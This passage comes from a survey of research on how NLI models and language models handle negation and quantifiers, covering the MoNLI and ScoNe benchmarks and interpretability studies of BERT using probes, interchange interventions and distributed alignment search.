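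OpenAI's o3 seems to have known the quantifiers well but followed a different convention from the benchmark's. The four inferences listed separately are exactly those that need at least one S to exist. Aristotle's logic, which the benchmark follows, assumes that S exist. In modern logic, "all S are P" and "no S are P" are both true if there are no S, so the answer to all four is "undetermined". Since o3 was almost perfect on everything else, this difference explains its 22.8% better than the conclusion of Jiang and colleagues, who cite that result as an example of even the strongest models lacking a stable grasp of quantifiers. However, o3 did not follow the modern convention consistently. In a separate task on rewording sentences, it accepted the step from "All S are P" to "Some P are S" 96.8% of the time, and that step also needs S to exist.

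Given the premise "some S are not P", GPT-4.1 correctly left "some S are P" undetermined 94.7% of the time, but left "no S are P" undetermined only 14.1% of the time. This is a mistake under any convention, because the two statements are negations of each other, so if one is undetermined, the other must be too.

All the sentences in these tests agreed with real-world knowledge, which might have helped or misled the models. A competition on syllogisms (arguments with two premises, such as "All A are B" and "All B are C") controlled for this by balancing its 960 arguments so that validity and believability vary independently (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026).

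Longer chains of quantifiers remain harder. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, six of them trained for extended reasoning, on 2,880 deduction problems with quantifiers. Accuracy fell as the logic became more complex, and it was higher when the right answer was "true" than when it was "false" or "unknown".

Nesting quantifiers has a similar effect. Sun and Venant's *Q-COMP* asked models to find the objects in a small diagram, described in words or shown as an image, that matched French descriptions such as "triangle connected to all the diamonds connected to at least one circle". The task tests the interpretation of embedded quantifiers separately from inference, since the model only has to apply the description to six objects. Accuracy dropped sharply as the nesting went from one quantifier to four, and "all", "no" and "several" caused particular difficulty. For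 "all", the convention about empty sets may again play a part. If no diamond is connected to a circle, every triangle counts as connected to all such diamonds, but a model that assumes there must be at least one such diamond will answer that no triangle matches. The largest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

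## Whether models can learn that "not" reverses a word relation

MED mixes many quantifiers, constructions and kinds of replacement, so a wrong answer can have several causes. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces a much narrower test, the Monotonicity NLI dataset (MoNLI). Each sentence pair differs by one noun, and the only downward operator is "not". A model that already knows that flowers are plants only has to learn that "not" reverses the direction of the inference.

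### Plants and flowers

Geiger and colleagues took random sentences from SNLI's training set, picked a noun in each, and looked up its hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet. They selected replacements by hand, keeping only words that also occurred in SNLI's training data and produced a grammatical sentence that made sense. Since both the sentences and the words come from SNLI, unfamiliar material can't explain the failure of a model trained on SNLI.

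Each replacement produces two items, one for each order of the sentences:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Label without "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three children are not holding plants | The three children are not holding flowers | Entailment | Neutral |
| The three children are not holding flowers | The three children are not holding plants | Neutral | Entailment |

If children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but children who are not holding flowers might be holding ferns. MoNLI has 1,476 items without negation and 1,202 in which "not" applies to the replaced noun. Half of the items in each part are entailments.

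Using both orders stops the usual shortcuts from working. The two items share exactly the same words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever overlap is high gets one right and the other wrong. Most hypothesis-only cues don't help either, because the two hypotheses differ only in the noun.

The noun still carries some information about the label, because under "not" the hypothesis with the more specific noun is always entailed. A classifier that could recognise specific nouns would therefore not need the premise. In SNLI the association is reversed, since general words like "animal" are more common in its entailments. That association is too weak to produce very high or very low scores by itself, but the noun could become a strong cue for a model trained on MoNLI's negated items.

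### Right without "not", wrong with it

Geiger and colleagues first tested four models that they had trained only on SNLI. Guessing would give 50% on either part of MoNLI.

| Model | SNLI test | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word representations | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% |
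| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT was the best model on ordinary items and much the worst on negated ones, where it got only about 26 of 1,202 (2.2%) right. As with HANS, a score this far below 50% is more informative than one near it, because a model can only score so low by telling the two orders apart almost every time and then choosing the wrong label. BERT had evidently learned the word relations but applied them as if "not" were absent. KIM showed the same pattern on MED, where better knowledge of word relations came with worse results in downward positions.

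A lack of training examples may not fully explain the models' errors. Only 38 items in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so mishandling them barely affects a model's overall performance. But Geiger and colleagues got almost the same results when they trained the models on both SNLI and MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such items, roughly 4% of its data.

They suggest that MultiNLI's negated pairs may not involve this kind of reasoning. Both sentences in a pair can contain a negation while the label depends on something else, such as a changed date or a different person. Yanaka and colleagues found hardly any downward inferences in MultiNLI, which supports this explanation.

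### Testing on nouns that training left out

The second experiment tested whether the models could learn the reversal when the data did require it. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned them on 1,002 negated items and tested them on the other 200, with no replaced noun occurring in both sets. The training items used 27 general nouns, such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and more specific words for each. The test items used "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal".

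Without this split, a model could memorise the answer for each pair of nouns, for example that "not plants" entails "not flowers". It could also memorise that the answer is usually "neutral" when a particular noun, such as "plants", appears in the hypothesis. Neither strategy helps with "dog" and "poodle" if both words are missing from the negated training items. The models had, however, seen these nouns in SNLI.

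| Model | Negated items with new nouns | SNLI before fine-tuning | SNLI after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word representations | 95.5% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 93.5% | 81.6% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 96.2% | 87.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

All four models passed, so they didn't fail the first experiment because they were unable to learn. But ESIM lost 31 points on SNLI, while BERT lost almost nothing. Each model had several versions, trained on different amounts of negated data, and these figures are for the version with the best average on the two test sets. Choosing the best version makes the results look slightly better than they should, but it can't explain such a large difference between ESIM and BERT.

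The SNLI scores matter because every item in the new-noun test contains "not", so a model can pass by always reversing the relation between the nouns, without checking for a negation. The simplest model scored 95.5% even though it only adds up word representations and so has no information about which part of the sentence "not" applies to. A model that always reversed the relation would do badly on SNLI, where many entailments replace "dog" with "animal", and this may partly explain ESIM's drop. BERT's stable score suggests that it reversed the relation only in negated sentences.

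Geiger and colleagues also ran controls to find out where the word knowledge came from. After training on the negated items, a BERT model pretrained on ordinary text but not on SNLI scored 96.7%, while a randomly initialised one scored 62.3%. The second model had no source of information that a poodle is a dog, so something other than word meaning must have raised its score above the 50% expected from guessing. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign of some statistical artefacts in the dataset.

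They do not identify the artefact. One possibility is that BERT splits rare words into several pieces, which would often make the sentence with the more specific noun slightly longer.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because "dog" and "building" account for 152 of the 200 test items, and a model's arbitrary reaction to those two families of words could change its score a lot. ESIM without pretrained word vectors scored 35.5%, about as far below chance as the untrained BERT was above it. The artefact can't explain most of BERT's success, since learning from ordinary text raised its score by more than 30 points. But a high score on new nouns doesn't prove that BERT works out the relation between the nouns and then reverses it, so Geiger and colleagues went on to examine its internal states.

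### Negations that cancel out and negations that don't matter

In MoNLI, "not" either applies to the replaced noun or is absent. Real sentences also contain negations that have no effect on the noun, and pairs of negations that cancel each other out. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) expands each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated items into a set of six that covers these cases. The table shows one set, slightly shortened. In each hypothesis, "racehorse" replaces "horse".

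| Premise | Negations that affect "horse" | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cowboy fell off a horse | None | Neutral |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | None of one | Neutral |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | None of two | Neutral |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | Both, so they cancel out | Neutral |
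| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | One | Entailment |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important | One of two | Entailment |

A model that ignores negation gets the first four right and the last two wrong, scoring about 67%. The next table compares this baseline with DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, and InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. DeBERTa's general training consisted of MultiNLI and two other large NLI datasets.

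| Negations that affect the noun | Ignoring negation | DeBERTa, general training | DeBERTa, MoNLI added | DeBERTa, MED added | InstructGPT, best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No negation in the sentence | 100% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 99% |
| None of one | 100% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 97% |
| None of two | 100% | 81.5% | 99.5% | 82.0% | 98% |
| Both | 100% | 91.0% | 8.9% | 58.9% | 89% |
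| One | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 99.5% | 69% |
| One of two | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 43% |

With general training, DeBERTa came close to ignoring negation. It did well when the negation didn't affect the noun, which also rules out the explanation that scores like BERT's 2.2% come from answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Negative words are a cue for contradiction in SNLI, but a model that relied on this cue would have failed on those items too.

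With MoNLI added to its training data, DeBERTa now reversed the inference when a negation applied to the noun. It usually left the inference unchanged when the negation was elsewhere in the sentence, although MoNLI has no items that teach this distinction directly. When two negations cancelled out, its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 8.9%. This pattern fits a rule that reverses the inference if any negation applies to the noun. The correct rule reverses it only if the number of such negations is odd, but the two rules give the same answers on MoNLI, which has no double negations. BERT made a similar mistake on MED after training on HELP.

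After training on ScoNe's own items as well, DeBERTa scored 100% in all six conditions, again on nouns missing from the training items. The training and test sets contained the same six arrangements of negations, so the perfect score doesn't show that DeBERTa could handle a new one, such as three negations.

InstructGPT's results show that an average score can be misleading. Researchers tried six ways of phrasing the question, each with and without solved examples. With the best phrasing, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, InstructGPT scored 82% overall, but only 69% and 43% in the two conditions where the label depends on noticing a negation.

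InstructGPT did much better when the task was to continue a story. In one story, Glen is not a fan of learning maths and finds out that his new school requires a calculus course. She et al. judged 92% of the model's continuations coherent without examples and 95% with them. They conclude that the model could reason about negation but had trouble with the NLI format.

However, the stories are also an easier test. They always go from the general to the specific, from maths to calculus, so they never test whether a model wrongly makes the reverse inference, that someone who dislikes calculus must also dislike maths.

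### Early language models without fine-tuning

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested several language models on 200 of MoNLI's negated items without giving them any examples. GPT-3 scored 54% and InstructGPT 47%, both within the range expected from guessing. InstructGPT's score fell to 40% when the researchers added a warning to the prompt that the question required reasoning about negation.

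The same warning improved InstructGPT's accuracy on other NLI tests of negation. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.7% on RTE pairs with "not" added to the main verb, and from 64.7% to 68.2% on a set about negations that affect only part of a sentence, such as "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had".

Truong and colleagues suggest that MoNLI was different because InstructGPT had learned how the nouns were related and applied that relation without reversing it. ChatGPT's explanation of one of its wrong answers fits this account. The account can only be partial, though, because a model that always made this mistake would score near 0%, as BERT did, not 40%.

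### Current models

Recent tests confirm the results for older and smaller models. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, and both scored 6.0% on negated MoNLI items. Fine-tuning directly on the negation datasets raised scores above 99% on several test sets. Without fine-tuning, three small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) scored 43.5% to 49.5% on MoNLI's negated items and 49.2% to 53.4% on ScoNe.

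Tan and Blanco then gave the models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. They ran this training separately for single words like "not", phrases like "no longer", and words with a negative prefix or suffix, like "unable", and then for all three types together. RoBERTa's score on the negated items rose to 21.5% after training on the phrases but fell to 4.5% after training on all three types.

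They report these changes as improvements in understanding negation, but most are less impressive than they look. A score of 21.5% is still far below chance. The smallest Llama model improved from 43.5% to 51.0%, which is only chance level. On ScoNe, the 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 53.4% to 64.4%, a large gain but still slightly below the score a model would get by ignoring negation.

Somewhat larger models can do well when the task involves negation but no hypernyms. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) used short statements about named people and places. For example, "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false but leaves "John visited PlaceB" undetermined. When both sentences described the same event, Qwen3-8B was almost perfect, whichever sentence contained "not".

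It also scored 98.9% when the prompt contained two irrelevant statements along with the relevant one. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant statement.

Doan and colleagues tested seven models, and three scored above 85% on every part of the test. The other four scored below 60% when the events did not match, so much of their difficulty was in recognising that the answer was undetermined. Because the test has no pairs like "plants" and "flowers", a model could pass it by comparing the events and checking whether both sentences are negated, without reversing a word relation.

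In *NegNLI-BR*, Westhelle and Moreira (2026) also found that many recent open models, including small ones, handle negation well. Their Portuguese dataset contrasts negations that change the label with negations that don't.

Small models can still have trouble finding a negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B ten solved examples and then asked it to mark the scope in new sentences. It was right 76.0% of the time when asked to copy out the scope, but only 32.6% when asked for just the last word. Copying out the scope includes giving its last word, so the lower score reflects trouble learning the answer format from the examples as well as any trouble with scope.

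Negated questions produce many more errors, even in commercial models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct, but the models often still answered "Madrid". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it.

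These rates are weak evidence about inference. People rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, so a model may respond as if the "not" were a mistake and answer the more common question. This is less likely with an NLI item, because the task is to classify the relation between two complete statements.

The best evidence on stronger models comes from Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026). *Not What You Meant* tests whether models can follow a stated definition of negation. In some logic programs, for example, "not" means only that a statement can't be proved. Bao and colleagues generated sets of rules whose consequences can differ under four definitions of negation, and translated the rules into ordinary language.

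Two frontier models scored 100% on the main set. The strongest open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the definition. All the open models were sensitive to rule order in more than half of the cases, although the order made no logical difference.

No MoNLI or ScoNe scores appear to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026. A model that can apply four definitions of "not" without error would probably have little trouble with "plants" and "flowers" under negation. But Bao and colleagues told the models how to interpret negation, while a model tested on MoNLI has to work out its effect without instructions.

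## What happens inside a model that gets negation right

After fine-tuning on some of MoNLI's negated items, BERT correctly labelled 90% of the rest, which contained new nouns. The most direct way to reach such answers has three steps:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, which runs either from specific to general or from general to specific.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
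3. Answer "entailment" if the result is specific to general, and "neutral" if it is general to specific.

Geiger and colleagues call this algorithm INFER, and they asked whether BERT had learned to carry it out. INFER gets every MoNLI item right because it applies the same rules they used to build the dataset.

BERT's correct answers can't show that it follows INFER. A model could give nearly all the same answers by judging only whether the hypothesis's noun is general or specific, and reversing that judgement under "not". It would fail only on nouns in between, like "dog", which is more specific than "animal" but more general than "poodle".

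### Reading the relation at 36 locations

BERT has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every word. Geiger and colleagues looked at three positions in the input: the two replaced nouns and a marker at the start, from which BERT computes its answer. Across the 12 layers, that makes 36 locations where BERT might store the relation between the nouns.

At each location they trained one probe to predict the relation and another to predict INFER's final answer. A probe can score well just by memorising its training items, so they also trained probes on a control task that paired the same vectors with random labels, which a probe can only learn by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With two labels, guessing gives 50% on the control task, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points.

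Probes could read the relation, with high accuracy and selectivity, everywhere except at the marker in layers 1 and 2. They could read INFER's final answer everywhere except at the marker in layers 1 to 4. So at the marker in layers 3 and 4, probes could read the relation but not yet the answer. This would make sense if BERT first brought the relation to the marker and then applied the negation.

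A probe could still show high selectivity on the control task even if BERT had never compared the two nouns. Geiger and colleagues assigned the random labels to inputs and trained and evaluated the probes on all of MoNLI, which has only 69 different hyponyms. A probe could therefore learn a list of general and specific nouns, which would help it predict the real relation but not the random labels. The classifiers that Levy and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

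Even a perfect probe shows only that a vector contains some information, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover a sentence's length from a vector even if the length has no effect on the model's answer. Similarly, RoBERTa's inferences on MED hardly improved when Rozanova and colleagues trained it to identify the direction of a context.

### Swapping one vector for another

To find out whether BERT uses the relation, Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions. They ran the model on item j and saved the vector at some location L. They then ran the model on item i, but replaced its vector at L with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

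INFER predicts what should happen. Let r(i) be the relation between the nouns in item i. If r(j) takes its place, the output should be

INFER[r(i) → r(j)](i) = INFER(i) if r(i) = r(j), and the opposite of INFER(i) if r(i) ≠ r(j)

If BERT keeps the relation at L and uses it from there, swapping the vectors should have the same effect as swapping the relations:

BERT[L(i) → L(j)](i) = INFER[r(i) → r(j)](i)

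Suppose item i contains "not", with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. The relation runs from general to specific and "not" reverses it, so the answer is entailment. Item j has "pugs" in the premise, "dogs" in the hypothesis and no "not". Its relation runs from specific to general. The effect of copying j's vector into the run on i depends on what the vector holds:

| What BERT takes from the copied vector | Answer for "trees" and "elms" after the swap |
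| --- | --- |
| The relation between the nouns | Neutral, because "not" now reverses specific to general |
| The final answer | Entailment, copied from "pugs" and "dogs" |
| Nothing | Entailment, as before |

If item j also contained "not", its own answer would be neutral, and the first two rows would predict the same result. So only swaps between a negated item and one without negation can distinguish a stored relation from a stored answer.

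### Seven million swaps

MoNLI has 2,678 items, so testing every pair at one location takes about 7 million swaps. Doing this at all 36 locations was impractical, so Geiger and colleagues tried a random sample of swaps at each and chose the most promising location, the hypothesis's noun in layer 3, for the full test.

They then linked two items whenever the swaps between them gave the results INFER predicts, and searched for groups in which every item was linked to every other. Within such a group, BERT behaves exactly as if the vector held the relation. The search kept only groups in which some swaps changed the answer, because if all the items had the same relation, INFER would predict no change from any swap, and even a vector that BERT ignored would pass.

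It found four separate groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If each link had been decided by a coin toss, the expected number of groups with more than 20 items would have been less than one hundred-millionth. Geiger and colleagues concluded from this that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of lexical entailment and negation.

The largest group is under 4% of MoNLI, and all four together make up about 9%. These figures understate how often the swaps worked, because a single failed swap keeps two items out of the same group. Even if nine in ten pairs were linked and the failures were scattered at random, we would expect the largest group to have only about 84 items. The share of all swaps that matched INFER would be easier to interpret than group size.

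Geiger and colleagues also gave reasons to think they had missed something. They fully tested only one location, and BERT might keep the relation in different places for different items. Swapping whole vectors may be too crude if the relation occupies only part of one. They also could not feasibly compute the largest fully linked group at this scale, so they used a quick method that removes the least-linked items one by one and can miss larger groups.

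The make-up of the largest group suggests another explanation, in which BERT has not yet worked out any relation between the words in layer 3. The group covers only 13 of the 69 hyponyms, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that it reflects a coherent area of meaning. But the vector at the hypothesis's noun presumably also represents the noun itself. If the premise is about dogs and the copied vector represents "animals", later layers may compare "dogs" with "animals" and correctly find that the second is more general. Among closely related words, this would often give the answer that INFER predicts. The comparison with a coin toss can't exclude this explanation, because it rules out only random effects.

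### Learning what to swap

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a finer method, distributed alignment search. It allows for models that spread one piece of information over many numbers in a vector, each of which also carries other information.

They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and subtracts 1.8. A positive total means "true".

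| Step | First number | Second number | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs 0 and 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Inputs 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| First number copied from the second row into the first | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |

The aim was to change the first input from 0 to 1, which should have made the output "true". The attempt failed because each internal number mixes both inputs. If a researcher first rotates both pairs back by 20 degrees, the numbers become 0 and 1 for one run and 1 and 1 for the other. Copying the first number then changes only the first input, and the network outputs "true" once the pair is rotated forward again.

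Nobody knows the right rotation for BERT in advance, so the method learns one. It rotates the vectors from both runs with a matrix R, copies a chosen block of numbers from one to the other, and rotates back:

new vector = R⁻¹(chosen block of R · vector(j) + remaining numbers of R · vector(i))

Training adjusts R until BERT's answers after the swaps agree with the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. BERT itself does not change.

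Geiger, Wu and colleagues took a publicly available BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI and fine-tuned it further on MoNLI, where it reached 100% accuracy. They then applied the method to this model, looking only at the marker's vector. The table shows how often the answer after a swap matched the prediction, for blocks of 256 numbers and the best of three training runs.

| What the swap should change | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
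| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The relation between the nouns | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| The relation, the presence of "not", or both | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| The identity of one noun | 88% | 96% | 88% |

In layer 9, one block of 256 rotated numbers behaved exactly like INFER's relation and another like its check for "not". The closest alignments without a rotation matched only 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. A brute-force search through blocks of unrotated numbers reportedly reached at most 64%, but the published figures are identical to those for a different task in the same study, so they are probably a copying error.

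This supports the earlier suspicion that swapping whole vectors was too crude, although the two BERT models were trained differently and the location also changed. The results in the table come from the same swaps used to train the rotation, and a rotation of 768 numbers has many adjustable values, so some of the match could come from fitting those particular swaps.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried the method on untrained networks, which could do no better than chance at the task. With small networks, no rotation made the swaps work. When the internal vectors were far larger than the input, the match rose above chance, because a large random network has so many directions to choose from. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the model is large.

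### A relation or two words

A block of numbers that behaves like the relation between "trees" and "elms" might contain only the two words. Copying both words into another run also copies their relation, so the swaps would work equally well. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the block, looking for a smaller part that would change the identity of one noun. In layer 9, they found one that matched the predictions 98% of the time.

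They concluded that the block was a "data structure" holding the identities of both nouns, not an abstract relation. On this reading, by layer 9 BERT has gathered the information needed to compute the relation, but the block does not yet contain the result. INFER still correctly summarises how the swaps affect BERT's answers, but its first step, finding the relation, must happen after the point where the block seemed to hold it.

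The same test gave a different result for a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. The network must answer "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does. In its first layer, the best rotation found a block for whether the left pair matched, and swaps of this block worked up to 99% of the time. Attempts to find the first object's identity inside the block matched only 50% or 51% of the time, as expected by chance, so the network had apparently kept whether the objects matched but discarded which objects they were.

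The 98% figure is weaker evidence for word identities in BERT than it seems, because BERT has only two answers to choose from and a noun's identity often goes with its relation to its partner. Suppose the swap is meant to replace the hypothesis's noun with "animal" in an item about dogs. If "animal" comes from an item where the premise's noun was "cat", the relation there also runs from specific to general, so copying only the relation would give the predicted answer too. The two explanations can predict different answers for nouns of middling generality. If "dog" comes from an item with "animal" in the premise and goes into one about poodles, the old relation is general to specific but the new one is specific to general. A test restricted to such cases would show more reliably whether the block contains the noun's identity or only the relation.

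### Directions that normally do nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change a model's answer in the predicted way through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The first number is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

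Suppose we take a run with input 1 and replace its value along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally with the value from a run with input 5. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had changed the input to 5, even though the swap left h₃ unchanged. This happens because the variation in the disconnected h₁ pushed the dormant h₂ away from 0.

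Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, the model continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They learned a direction that should carry the order of the names, once in a block of neurons in layer 8 that contributes little to the task and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

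| Part swapped between two sentences | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole neuron block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

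At 100%, the model would on average no longer prefer either name. Replacing the whole neuron block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within the block removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on a component that cannot affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect without this component.

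Several developers of distributed alignment search replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the test to h₃, the number that carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of that direction also removes 80% of its effect, and the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that a swap that changes only 4.2% of answers has found nothing, whereas their own studies routinely report much higher figures, such as about 85% for the language model Alpaca.

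The reply shows that the test can give false positives. It is less convincing about GPT-2, because it doesn't explain why one direction has a large effect when the whole block has almost none. Makelov and colleagues also defend measuring preferences, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer. Three parts that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

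This objection is weaker against the MoNLI result than against the neuron block result. The swaps changed BERT's answers as predicted every time. They also acted on the marker's vector between layers, which is the counterpart of the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. But nobody appears to have tested whether the MoNLI directions have dormant and disconnected parts.

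### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A rotation is only one way to translate a model's vectors into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes further assumptions, which they consider realistic. Different inputs must always lead to different internal vectors, and each layer must have some possible vector that leads to each output. The set of inputs must be countable, as it is for text, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

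If no two inputs share an internal vector, an unrestricted function can in effect recognise each input and map it to whatever vector produces the desired answer. The function then carries out the algorithm itself, so the match provides no information about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

They also showed that such functions can be learned in practice. On the task with two names, a flexible mapping achieved a 100% match between an algorithm and untrained language models. It also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping achieved an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations gave more sensible results, with a match that rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

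The theorem doesn't apply to rotations, so it doesn't refute the MoNLI result. But it does mean the result depends on the assumption that models store information in a form that a rotation can separate. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard defend this as a reasonable working assumption, because later parts of a network can easily read information in this form and they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to use a variable in any other form. Sutter and colleagues consider the question more open and cite several studies that found non-linear encodings.

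Restricting the mapping to rotations may not be enough, either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations and other linear mappings can also fit spurious features. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject should not affect whether the verb is plural, but a mapping can still exploit an extra neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

Both sides suggest looking at generalisation. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed when they trained it on some names and tested it on others. The equivalent test for MoNLI would be to learn the rotation from swaps between some families of nouns and test it on others, as the original experiment did for BERT's answers. The rotation should still work on the other families if it captures the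 relation, but not if it is fitted to particular words.

### How language models complete a sentence with "not"

The experiments on MoNLI used BERT models fine-tuned for the task. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of six open language models without fine-tuning them. They used 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One sentence in each pair contained a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other was the same sentence without it. For each sentence, they checked whether the model scored the right answer higher than the right answer for the other sentence, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

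| Model | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", late attention blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Adding the negation moved the models' scores towards the right answer in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough to change which answer scored highest.

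Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the middle and late layers. Attention carries information from one word's position to another's. Some of these late components promote words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When the researchers stopped the final position from receiving information from the rest of the sentence after a certain layer, accuracy rose by 8 to 21 points (last column of the table). These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they tested it on. Even with this change, the models got about a third of the negated sentences wrong.

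They then traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process negation. By about layer 4 of Llama's 32, a simple classifier could detect from the vector at the negated word whether "not" came before it. Around layer 14, attention carried information about the negated phrase to the end of the sentence, and blocking it there sharply reduced accuracy. Blocking attention a few layers later, around layer 17, increased accuracy, so some components there were harmful.

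A model could handle "not gas" by suppressing words related to gas, or by building a representation of what is left, such as "solid". Zhou and colleagues listed the words that each attention layer promoted or suppressed most and had another language model check them. The promoted words included some related to the negated phrase, like "solid", for more than 80% of the sentences, and the suppressed words included some related to the original concept for more than 30%. They concluded that models do both, but rely more on building a new representation.

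The comparison between 80% and 30% is not quite fair, because many words fit "not in Asia", since any other continent will do, while far fewer are closely related to Asia. With ten words from each of nine layers, some matches will also occur by chance, but chance would not explain why matches were most frequent at layer 14, where blocking attention did the most damage.

Representing "not gas" as something like "solid" helps a model finish a sentence, but it would not be enough for MoNLI. To infer that "The children are not holding flowers" follows from "The children are not holding plants", a model must recognise that flowers are among the things the plants sentence rules out. Representing something else the children might be holding doesn't help with that.

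## Attempts to remove the shortcuts from data and training

Some researchers have tried to change the data so that a cue no longer predicts the label, while others have kept the data and changed how the model trains on it.

### Deleting easy items or giving them less weight

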